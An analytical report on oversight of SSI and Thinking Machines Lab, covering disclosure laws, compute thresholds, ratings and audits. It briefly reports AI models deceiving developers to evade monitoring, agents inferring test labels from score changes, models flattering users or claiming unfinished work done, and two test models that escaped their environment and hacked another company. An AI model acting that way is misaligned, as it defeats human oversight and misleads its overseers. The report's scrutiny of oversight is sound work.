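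A company can also publish some of its work and keep the rest private. OpenAI published its models' progress on perplexity, despite what it called the data's "competitive sensitivity", to help laboratories agree on common limits. SSI could publish a list of its safety tests without revealing how it trains its models.

If SSI reported that its models reliably apply human values in unfamiliar situations, competitors would learn that its approach to generalization works and might redirect their own research towards it. SSI has so far published neither a result like that nor a list of its tests, but it would have a better reason to withhold the result.

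Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought in 2023 that OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy. But she objected to leaving such decisions to individual companies and wanted independent third parties to do more to assess the risks. Her proposal addresses the worry about capabilities better than full publication does, because an examiner can check a lab's work without revealing it to competitors.

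### MIRI's closed research programme

MIRI's programme is a useful precedent because the institute later reported how it had gone. The programme began in 2017, partly to find entirely new foundations for optimisation, the process by which a system searches for good solutions. MIRI wanted an alternative to the training methods behind today's AI, and hoped it would produce systems that people could understand and align from the start. Soares called the approach "a straight shot at the core research problems", and SSI's founders later used similar words.

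When MIRI adopted its secrecy policy in November 2018, it expected "a significant net speed-up to our research progress". Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to fail soon, and some hoped it might eventually lead to ways to address every basic alignment problem.

Two years later he reported that the project had "largely failed". In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether the problem was how they had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They had also been moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. Some staff left as the institute changed direction, while others tried to rescue parts of the research.

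Between those two reports, outsiders could learn the project's general aims, the kind of software it used, and how many people MIRI was hiring, but not which ideas the researchers had tried or how the tests had turned out. In *2018 in review*, published in May 2019, MIRI called 2018 "a great year" in which research had "continued apace". In December 2019 it wrote that it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results so far.

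The disappointment was the best clue, because MIRI was asking for donations at the time and had reason to sound confident. "Steady progress" was much weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because staff who believed in the project would probably have written it whether or not the research was about to fail. By the end of 2019, a careful reader could have become more doubtful but could not have predicted the collapse or helped prevent it.

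Outsiders could not judge MIRI's closed project from its published work. The papers and essays it continued to release were on other subjects, including new mathematical models of agents, and MIRI warned in 2019 that its write-ups did not necessarily represent its research as a whole. Donors still gave it more than $6 million in 2020. Some of them may have had private information, but the public had little more than Soares's word about the project.

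Alignment was MIRI's whole purpose, so its silence gave outsiders no reason to doubt its priorities, but it still kept them from seeing that the work was in trouble. One case doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure, since public research programmes fail too and Soares named other possible causes. In *Superintelligence is within reach*, Safe Superintelligence promises that its safety "always remains ahead" of its capabilities, which is a claim about results as well as priorities. Outsiders could be certain that Sutskever meant it and still not know whether it was true.

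Unlike SSI, MIRI depended on donors and published regular reviews of its work, and when the project failed it said so publicly. SSI could report a similar failure privately to its investors, or to nobody. A failure at SSI could also have worse consequences, because SSI plans to advance capabilities as fast as it can, while MIRI was not building powerful AI systems when its alignment research stalled.

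## What the law makes the two companies disclose

SSI and Thinking Machines decide how much alignment research to publish, but laws in the United States and Europe now require some AI developers to disclose facts about their models and how they manage risk. Each law covers only developers that meet its criteria. Thinking Machines probably meets the European criteria by a narrow margin. SSI could soon meet California's criteria without having to disclose any information to the public.

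### Which developers the laws cover

Most of these laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, but nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run in which it intends to use that much compute. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

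New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 matched its revenue test to California's and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Unlike SB 53, the Act explicitly ties its coverage to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes it as applying to developers that make their models available in New York, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes a wider phrase, "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state.

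Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes as modelled on California's law. The duties to inform the state and protect whistleblowers begin in January 2027, and those to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

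The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of revenue. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Some duties begin before release |
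| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | The model needs a link to New York, such as users there |
| Illinois, SB 315 | On California's pattern | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Reaches developers whose models people in Illinois can use |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic-risk duties | None | The developer must place the model on the EU market |

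### How much compute Inkling took

Thinking Machines' model card and launch announcement for Inkling don't state the model's training compute, but outsiders can estimate it from the number of active parameters and the amount of training data. The model card gives 41 billion active parameters but not the amount of training data. The launch announcement gives that as 45 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which developers divide text, images and sound. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* repeats both numbers.

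The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model processes the token. About four more happen when the training algorithm works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. For Inkling this gives

$$6 \times (41 \times 10^{9}) \times (45 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The count has to use active parameters because Inkling sends each token through only a few of its specialised sub-networks. Using all 975 billion parameters would give 2.6 × 10²⁶, which would wrongly put Inkling above California's threshold.

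The rule covers only pre-training. It leaves out synthetic data, reinforcement learning and part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. Reinforcement learning could matter, since Thinking Machines put Inkling through more than 30 million practice attempts. The company hasn't said how long they were. As a rough upper limit, if each of 30 million attempts filled Inkling's whole context window of a million tokens, and producing a token and then learning from it took eight operations per active parameter, the attempts would add about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of 2.1 × 10²⁵. Real attempts were probably much shorter, so they likely added only a small fraction of that 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

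The pre-training estimate is about 11% above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so a 10% error could put the true figure below it. But including what the estimate omits would mostly raise the total, and Recital 111 of the AI Act counts synthetic data and fine-tuning. Inkling is therefore probably over the threshold. It is very unlikely to be over 10²⁶, because even the generous total is only about a fifth of that.

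Inkling-Small has 12 billion active parameters. Thinking Machines hasn't given the model's token count, but if it was also 45 trillion, pre-training took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the first model to pass 10²⁶, in February 2025, and projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Thinking Machines says its future models will use more compute. The company would need to use about nine times the compute of Inkling's pre-training to come under California's law.

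### What the EU rules mean for Inkling

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers are exempt from the first two requirements if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. Inkling, which has an Apache 2.0 licence and public weights, looks like a good candidate for this exemption.

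However, the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so Inkling loses it if the estimate is right. Thinking Machines could still argue under Article 52 that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. That argument would be reasonable because stronger open models were already available, but the European Commission could reject it. Inkling-Small probably qualifies for the exemption.

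A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. Companies plan their compute in advance, so Thinking Machines would probably have known well before the July release. Article 55 would then require it to evaluate Inkling, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

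Thinking Machines Lab has made at least one disclosure on the EU's form. Its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) says the company placed Inkling on the EU market on 15 July 2026 and had not signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to demonstrate compliance. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

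The summary, the model card and the launch announcement don't mention a notification to the Commission, so Thinking Machines may or may not have sent one. The summary does name an authorised representative in the EU. Open-source developers from outside the EU need a representative only if their model poses systemic risk, so this is weak evidence that the company thought Inkling might, though a cautious company might have named one anyway.

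Outsiders could not have settled the compute question from the form alone. Thinking Machines ticked the largest box, for more than 10 trillion text tokens, but the rule of thumb gives only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 10 trillion tokens, well under the threshold. Outsiders can make the estimate because of the company's voluntary announcement. On safety, the company discloses in the summary only that it works with vendors and experts on specialised datasets, "e.g. safety".

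### What the states require of Thinking Machines

None of the three state laws on frontier models applies to Inkling at its present size. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish basic facts about their training data, regardless of compute or revenue. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* closely follows the law's list of topics, from the use of personal information to when data collection began, but contains nothing about how the company trains models to behave.

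If Thinking Machines trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP while its revenue was below $500 million, SB 53 would require it to publish a short report with each new frontier model. The report must include details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use, most of which Inkling's model card already covers. Only developers with revenue above $500 million must publish safety information. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and their report on each model must summarise the risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators.

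Summaries can be very short, though. Thinking Machines reported the findings of its four outside testers in one sentence, and SB 53 may not require much more. The company's release policy, which it describes as incomplete, would need work before it could serve as the framework SB 53 requires. A developer's framework must describe its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its cybersecurity for unreleased weights and its plans for handling incidents, and the developer must explain any major change to the framework within 30 days.

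### A training run past 10²⁶ FLOP at SSI

SSI expects its deal with Nvidia to give it ten times its former computing power by the summer of 2027. If its machines could do 10¹⁸ useful operations a second before the expansion (an invented figure), a run of 10²⁶ operations would have taken more than three years. With ten times the power, it would take about four months, so a run that was impractical before could become an ordinary project.

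SSI would become a frontier developer under California's SB 53 as soon as it started such a run, but without revenue it would not be a large frontier developer. The law also counts the revenue of a company's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. Nvidia's reported investment would buy roughly a seventh of SSI, which doesn't by itself suggest control.

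| Duty under SB 53 | SSI, with no revenue | The same company with over $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Publish a report on each new model | At release, without safety results | At release, with a summary of safety results |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 15 days |
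| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Pay civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

SB 53's rule on internal use would fit SSI best. A company that builds powerful systems and keeps them in its own laboratory creates its main risks there, and the rule requires large developers to assess those risks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. But the rule would not apply to SSI until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

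SSI's remaining duties are also weak. It would have to report an incident, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. An incident halfway through a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP might also fall outside the reporting rule, because the model may not yet count as a "frontier model".

The ban on misleading statements could in principle cover SSI's promise that its safety "always remains ahead" of its capabilities, if SSI knew this was no longer true. Such a case would be difficult to bring because the promise specifies no measure, the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company of SSI's size would face no penalty.

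The California legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, writing that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be needed. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which companies meet the definitions. Outsiders mostly can't do this now, because a company can start a run of 10²⁶ FLOP without telling the public.

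New York and Illinois laws are unlikely to add much to what SSI must disclose before it releases a model. SSI works from Palo Alto and Tel Aviv and has no model that people in New York or Illinois can use. If Illinois law did apply, SSI would have to report incidents faster, within 72 hours, or within 24 when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

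In the EU, SSI's duty to disclose depends on its plans. The AI Act excludes research and development on a model before it reaches the market, but the two-week period for notifying the Commission can start before training ends. These rules are consistent if only developers that intend to release the model in the EU have to notify. SSI would then have to notify the Commission during training if it planned a European release, and it would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP long before California's. Without such a plan, it would not have to disclose anything. Sutskever has left open whether SSI will release anything before superintelligence, so the company could plausibly claim to have no plan.

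SSI's website apparently had no safety policy in August 2026, and none of these laws would have required one from a company without revenue. SSI also has no model on the EU market to which the code of practice could apply. Any incident report it made to California would be confidential.

A release would add little to SSI's disclosure duties. The company could sell a superintelligent system in California after publishing the languages it supports, its intended uses and a few other basic facts. Even if a first product earned billions, the heavier duties would apply only from the following calendar year. SB 53 also requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but it doesn't settle whether that includes a model that has changed itself in use, as Sutskever's idea of a model that keeps learning from its work would allow.

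### What the disclosures would reveal about alignment

SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which involve certain behaviour by a model and could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. One such behaviour is giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, which is misuse. Another is evading the control of the developer or user, which is an alignment failure. The law also covers cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, which could be either, depending on whether somebody told the model to do it.

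The clearest alignment provision is in the definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Apollo Research tested Inkling for something close to this, but the law excludes deception in a test that developers designed to provoke it, and the deception must also demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, some agents worked out the test labels by watching how their scores changed. That was a useful warning about alignment, but a company would almost certainly not have to report it. A company would also not have to report a model that flatters its users or says it has finished a job it abandoned.

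The public would learn little even about the incidents that qualify. Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. Starting in January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that combines the details and doesn't name the companies. Readers might learn that a model had deceived its developer, but not whether the model was SSI's. Developers can also remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe the kind of information removed and keep the full version for five years.

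For models with systemic risk, Annex XI of the AI Act requires the technical documentation to describe evaluation results and, where relevant, adversarial testing and changes to the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". If Inkling is over the systemic-risk threshold, the EU's AI Office could ask Thinking Machines for the results it kept out of its model card, such as those on deception and sabotage, but the public would have no right to see them. The safety chapter of the code of practice also requires signatories to assess risks including loss of control and harmful manipulation, but Thinking Machines has not signed it.

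Illinois will go further than California by requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, to check that they comply, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own framework, but a company with a modest framework could pass every audit. None of the laws requires a company to disclose how much of its staff or computing power it devotes to alignment.

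### What staff may report

If SSI began a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, its employees would have stronger rights than the public. SB 53 bars every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from punishing "covered employees" for certain disclosures or making them sign contracts that prevent those disclosures. These are employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate.

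SB 53 protects an employee's report only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An SSI researcher who found that a model was hiding its behaviour from monitors, in a way that threatened a catastrophe, could report it. A researcher who knew only that SSI had cut its alignment team in half could not rely on this rule, even if the cut broke the founders' promise to keep safety ahead. The rule also does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. OpenAI's old policy of threatening former staff's equity if they criticised the company would therefore conflict with SB 53 only where it stopped covered employees from making protected reports.

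This part of the law has force against a small company because it doesn't depend on the attorney general's penalties. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for an immediate order to stop it and recover legal fees. If the employee shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. An employee's report could be the main way the state learns of a problem at SSI before any release.

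California's general whistleblower law still protects staff outside the narrow definition, such as a researcher who works only on capabilities, when they report violations of SB 53. Neither law is likely to protect SSI's employees in Tel Aviv. The special rules would apply to Thinking Machines only once it started a training run large enough to make it a frontier developer. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois adds its own protections and confidential reporting channels in January. The EU extends its general whistleblower rules to violations of the AI Act.

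### Federal law in December 2026

Congress could still replace the state rules. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, but as of 29 November 2026 none of the main federal attempts to override those laws was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump's June 2026 order gives the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, but companies may decline, so neither SSI nor Thinking Machines has to submit a model.

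The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stronger laws. She had not released the full text. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues thought it unclear what form their AI legislation would take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

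Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems. It would not currently apply to SSI, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act might matter more to SSI, because accounts of the bill mention a compute test but no revenue test. If the final text imposed duties from the start of training, SSI could have to give the federal government the kind of information about unreleased models that California requires only from companies with large revenues.

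## Checks by ratings, evaluators, auditors and staff

The law requires little disclosure about alignment from SSI and Thinking Machines, so outsiders depend mostly on checks that a company can refuse. Ratings organisations grade what companies publish, evaluators test models, auditors examine records, and employees sometimes speak in public. Most of these checks work best on companies that already disclose a lot.

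### Safety ratings

The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its summer edition did not cover SSI or Thinking Machines. Seven independent experts graded nine other companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous abilities, safety frameworks, and plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

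The institute chose companies mainly by the strength of their released models, using a public leaderboard as it stood on 11 April 2026. SSI had released no model to rank. Thinking Machines released its first model on 15 July, six weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so a later edition could include the company if its models rank high enough. The institute made one exception for DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten but was kept for another round because of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". That description fits SSI at least as well, but the institute applied it only to a company it was already grading.

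Parts of the index would not work on SSI. At least ten of the 37 indicators need a model, since six concern how a company assesses its flagship model and four are benchmark results. Most of the others rely on documents. The institute told four companies to publish a full safety framework, and all four got a D- or an F in that area. xAI, which had published one, got a D. The experts therefore treated a missing framework about as harshly as a poor one.

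This is reasonable if the aim is to push companies to publish, but it makes the grade hard to interpret. The institute admits that companies control what they disclose, which makes it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that official reports are truthful. If it gave SSI an F, readers would mainly learn that SSI is secretive, which they already know.

Thinking Machines would probably get a mixed result. The experts look for outside testing before release and support for outside safety research, and the company has done both. They also look for a published statement of how models should behave and a signature on the EU's code of practice. Thinking Machines has kept its statement private and has not signed the code. Another indicator is whether a company stops customers from disabling safeguards through fine-tuning, which a company that publishes its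 weights can hardly do.

The institute also sent the nine companies a survey on outside testing, the use of models inside the company, whistleblowing policies and safety teams. Five replied. Companies could answer most of these questions without revealing research, so a survey is one of the easiest ways for a secretive lab to disclose something useful. The institute can't check the answers, though, and a lab that lied would face little risk of exposure unless an employee spoke up.

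SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks. It assesses whether a company identifies its risks, sets measurable limits, plans what to do when a model reaches those limits and makes someone responsible. In 2025 its founder, Siméon Campos, said Google had scored comparatively low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. SSI apparently has no published framework, so it could have excellent research and still get no score. Thinking Machines' release policy addresses some of the same criteria, but the company calls it incomplete.

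Researchers at Stanford publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about their models. The October 2023 and May 2024 editions came out before either company announced itself, and neither had a model to assess until July 2026. An index like this suits a secretive lab better than a safety grade does. It measures only disclosure, so a score near zero for SSI would be accurate.

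### Voluntary commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies pledged to write frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks. Sutskever announced SSI a month later, and neither SSI nor Murati's Thinking Machines Lab is a known signatory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, admits companies that develop and deploy frontier models, so SSI would not qualify because it deploys nothing.

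According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger limit, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. Outsiders noticed the retreat because the companies had put their pledges in writing. SSI has never put a limit in writing, so it could lower its standards without outsiders knowing.

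President Trump announced the newest commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Several others, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, attended without signing. Nvidia has invested in SSI, but its signature does not commit SSI.

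A company that signs agrees to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. It gives an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works.
3. It has an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same safeguards.
4. It sets up an independent committee of its board, which receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

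Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the monitoring applies during training as well as after release. The accord could therefore cover a model that SSI never sold, while most of the duties in the state laws would not. SSI might have to make real changes to comply, since it has not disclosed who sits on its board or whether any members are independent.

The accord has no legal force, the government appoints no auditor, and the signatories have yet to agree on common standards for testing. According to the published accounts, the auditor reports to the board committee and has no duty to report to the public. If SSI signed, outsiders would know that an independent auditor was supposed to be checking the company, but not what the auditor found. The same is largely true of Thinking Machines, although it already has some experience with outside testers.

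### Testers and embedded evaluators

Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models by agreement with their developers. The federal reviews under Trump's June 2026 order are also voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026). These reviews start from a planned release, so federal agencies have no occasion to use them to examine SSI. Thinking Machines could take part with its next model, having already let the four organisations test Inkling.

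Testers of this kind examine a model, usually near the end of its development, and learn little about the company that built it. Embedded evaluators would work inside a laboratory for longer and see how it makes decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in September 2026 as part of a call to slow the most advanced AI work. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that his two rivals supported the call. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, but that promise does not bind SSI or Thinking Machines.

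An evaluator embedded at SSI could answer several questions that the company has not publicly answered, and would not need to publish any research to do so. The evaluator would mainly need access to records that a company keeps anyway.

The inspector would check staffing by comparing the payroll with the list of projects and interviewing people about their work over the past few months. At a company with about 50 employees, the inspector could talk to nearly everyone. The published result might be a range, such as "between five and ten people work mainly on alignment", which would not identify anyone or reveal a method.

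**Share of computing power.** Large computer clusters run software that records each job, how many processors it used and for how long. If *A* is the set of alignment jobs, *c* the number of processors a job used and *h* the hours it ran, the alignment share is

$$s = \frac{\sum_{j \in A} c_j h_j}{\sum_{j} c_j h_j}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab runs 10,000 processors for 90 days, or 21.6 million processor-hours, and labels 1.5 million of those hours, about 6.9%, as alignment. An inspector then draws a random sample of the hours labeled alignment and finds that a fifth went to capability work. The corrected figure is 1.2 million hours, or 5.6%. Comparing the total hours with electricity use and cloud bills would show whether the lab had left any machines out of the records.

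The inspector and the lab would first need to agree on whether the total includes idle processors. If a third of the processors sat idle, the same 1.5 million hours would be 10.4% of the computing power actually used. OpenAI never defined the total for the 20% it promised the Superalignment team. An inspector could also have used the records to count how often the team asked for extra capacity and how often executives refused, which would have settled another part of the dispute. At Thinking Machines, the inspector would need to decide whether customers' jobs on Tinker belong in the total.

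To check a decision to stop a training run, the inspector would look for three dated records: the limit the lab set before the run, the test result that crossed it, and the log showing when the run stopped. The inspector could also ask who had the authority to stop the run and whether anyone had overruled them. This authority is unclear even at companies that publish much more. The Future of Life Institute's experts want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group, and they could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

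An inspector who read only a sample of the records could miss something important. If a lab crossed its own limits in 3 of 100 training runs and the inspector examined 30 runs chosen at random, the inspector would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all three. Full access to the records, or a right to search them, would mostly solve this.

Other problems are harder to solve with access. Inspectors won't find failed deception tests at a lab that never runs them, breaches at a lab with very loose limits, or records of decisions that nobody wrote down. A lab may also stop a training run because it was going badly and later cite safety as the reason. Most importantly, an inspector could confirm that SSI uses a tenth of its computing power for alignment but couldn't say whether the work will succeed, because there is no accepted test yet for whether a superintelligent system is aligned.

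Alignment research is also hard to define at SSI. Sutskever thinks better generalization may help with both alignment and capabilities, so SSI might honestly classify most of its research as alignment. An inspector could publish two figures for alignment's share of research, one counting only work aimed at making models behave as intended and one that also counts work on generalization. If the figures were, say, 4% and 70%, readers would see how much SSI's safety claim depended on Sutskever being right about generalization.

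An evaluator's independence matters as much as its access. In its latest survey, the institute asked companies whether outside evaluators had financial or governance ties to them, or depended on them commercially. Nvidia, which saw SSI's research before investing, would not count as independent by that standard. An inspector would also need the right to publish unfavourable findings. The lab could remove trade secrets from a report, but Thinking Machines' grant terms would be a poor model because they let the company withhold approval for any reason.

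### What staff can reveal

Employees know the answers to most of these questions, so outsiders watch what they sign and where they go. On 28 July 2026 employees of the large AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It had 1,386 signatures by 19 September. The week before the statement came out, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

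People from both companies signed. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories from the first day, when it had 1,134 names. All but 18 worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Six of those 18 worked at Thinking Machines, which is a lot for a company of its size. Schulman headed the list as chief scientist, which confirms that he still held the post that summer. That copy did not include Murati, Weng or anyone from SSI, but Sutskever had signed by 30 July.

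Some signatories explained their views in comments. Schulman hoped that laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate "voluntarily", before the government got involved. His colleague Luke Drago wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands, and that working on the problem early was the best way to avoid this. The same worry appears in Thinking Machines' essay on concentrated power. Sutskever thought that future AI would require unprecedented measures, but that pacing would only work internationally and "a bad implementation can make things worse", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’ before Altman’s White House*.

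A signature is weak evidence that a company prioritizes alignment, because these people risked little by signing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement contains no call for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours, according to Infobae, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing was therefore hardly a revolt by staff against their employers. Slower progress at the frontier could also help smaller labs catch up, though there is no sign that this motivated Schulman or Sutskever.

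The signatories also disagreed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Both could sign because the statement calls only for the tools needed to slow down. The signatures from the two companies show that some senior people there take the risk seriously, but they do not show what either company does about it.

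The list is more useful as a record of where people work. Leike and Kirchner, who brought the weak-to-strong research to Anthropic, signed as employees there. Leo Gao, who had studied over-optimised reward models with Schulman, signed as an OpenAI employee. So did Tong Mu and Alec Helyar, who are listed first on the rule-based rewards paper, Helyar with the title of research manager for safety. The OpenAI signatures are some of the clearest public evidence that people from the second strand of the company's alignment work stayed there.

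The list has much less detail about what Thinking Machines' staff do. One of the six works on training infrastructure. Two are "members of technical staff", a title companies give to all kinds of researchers and engineers, and two gave no title. Job advertisements, such as the company's invitation to join its safety team, have the same limitation.

Departures can be more informative, especially when someone gives a reason and loses something by doing so. Outsiders learned more about OpenAI's priorities from Leike's complaint in 2024 than from any of the company's announcements, and Kahn's sources then supplied the detail. A similar resignation from SSI would be striking because so few people work there. Outsiders learn far less from polite exits like Schulman's and Weng's.

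Confidentiality agreements limit what employees can reveal. A researcher under a typical agreement may sign a letter about the whole industry, since that reveals nothing about the employer, but may not say how many colleagues work on alignment or how much computing power they get. Some companies go further. The Future of Life Institute's experts criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and OpenAI once threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity.

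Neither SSI nor Thinking Machines has published the terms its employees sign. If those terms forbid talking about research, outsiders can infer as little from employees' silence as from a secretive company's. Whistleblower law protects some reports to the authorities, but those reports would not normally reach the public.

Anonymity protects staff less at a small company. *Pacing the Frontier* let people withhold their names, and 267 of the first 1,134 signatories did so, but the list still gave their employers. An anonymous signatory from SSI would be one of about 50 people, compared with thousands at Anthropic.

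The table sets out which checks outsiders could use on each company in December 2026.

| Check | What it needs from the company | SSI | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | A highly ranked released model, and published documents | No | Not graded yet, but possible |
| SaferAI's ratings | A published safety framework | No | Only in part, because its policy is incomplete |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | A released model | No | Possible since July 2026 |
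| Seoul commitments | A signature and a safety framework | Not a known signatory | Not a known signatory |
| Frontier Model Forum | Membership, open to companies that deploy frontier models | No | Not a known member |
| White House accord | A signature, an outside auditor and an independent board committee | Not among the first signatories | Not among the first signatories |
| Outside tests of a model | Access to the model before release | Only if SSI invites testers | Yes, used for Inkling |
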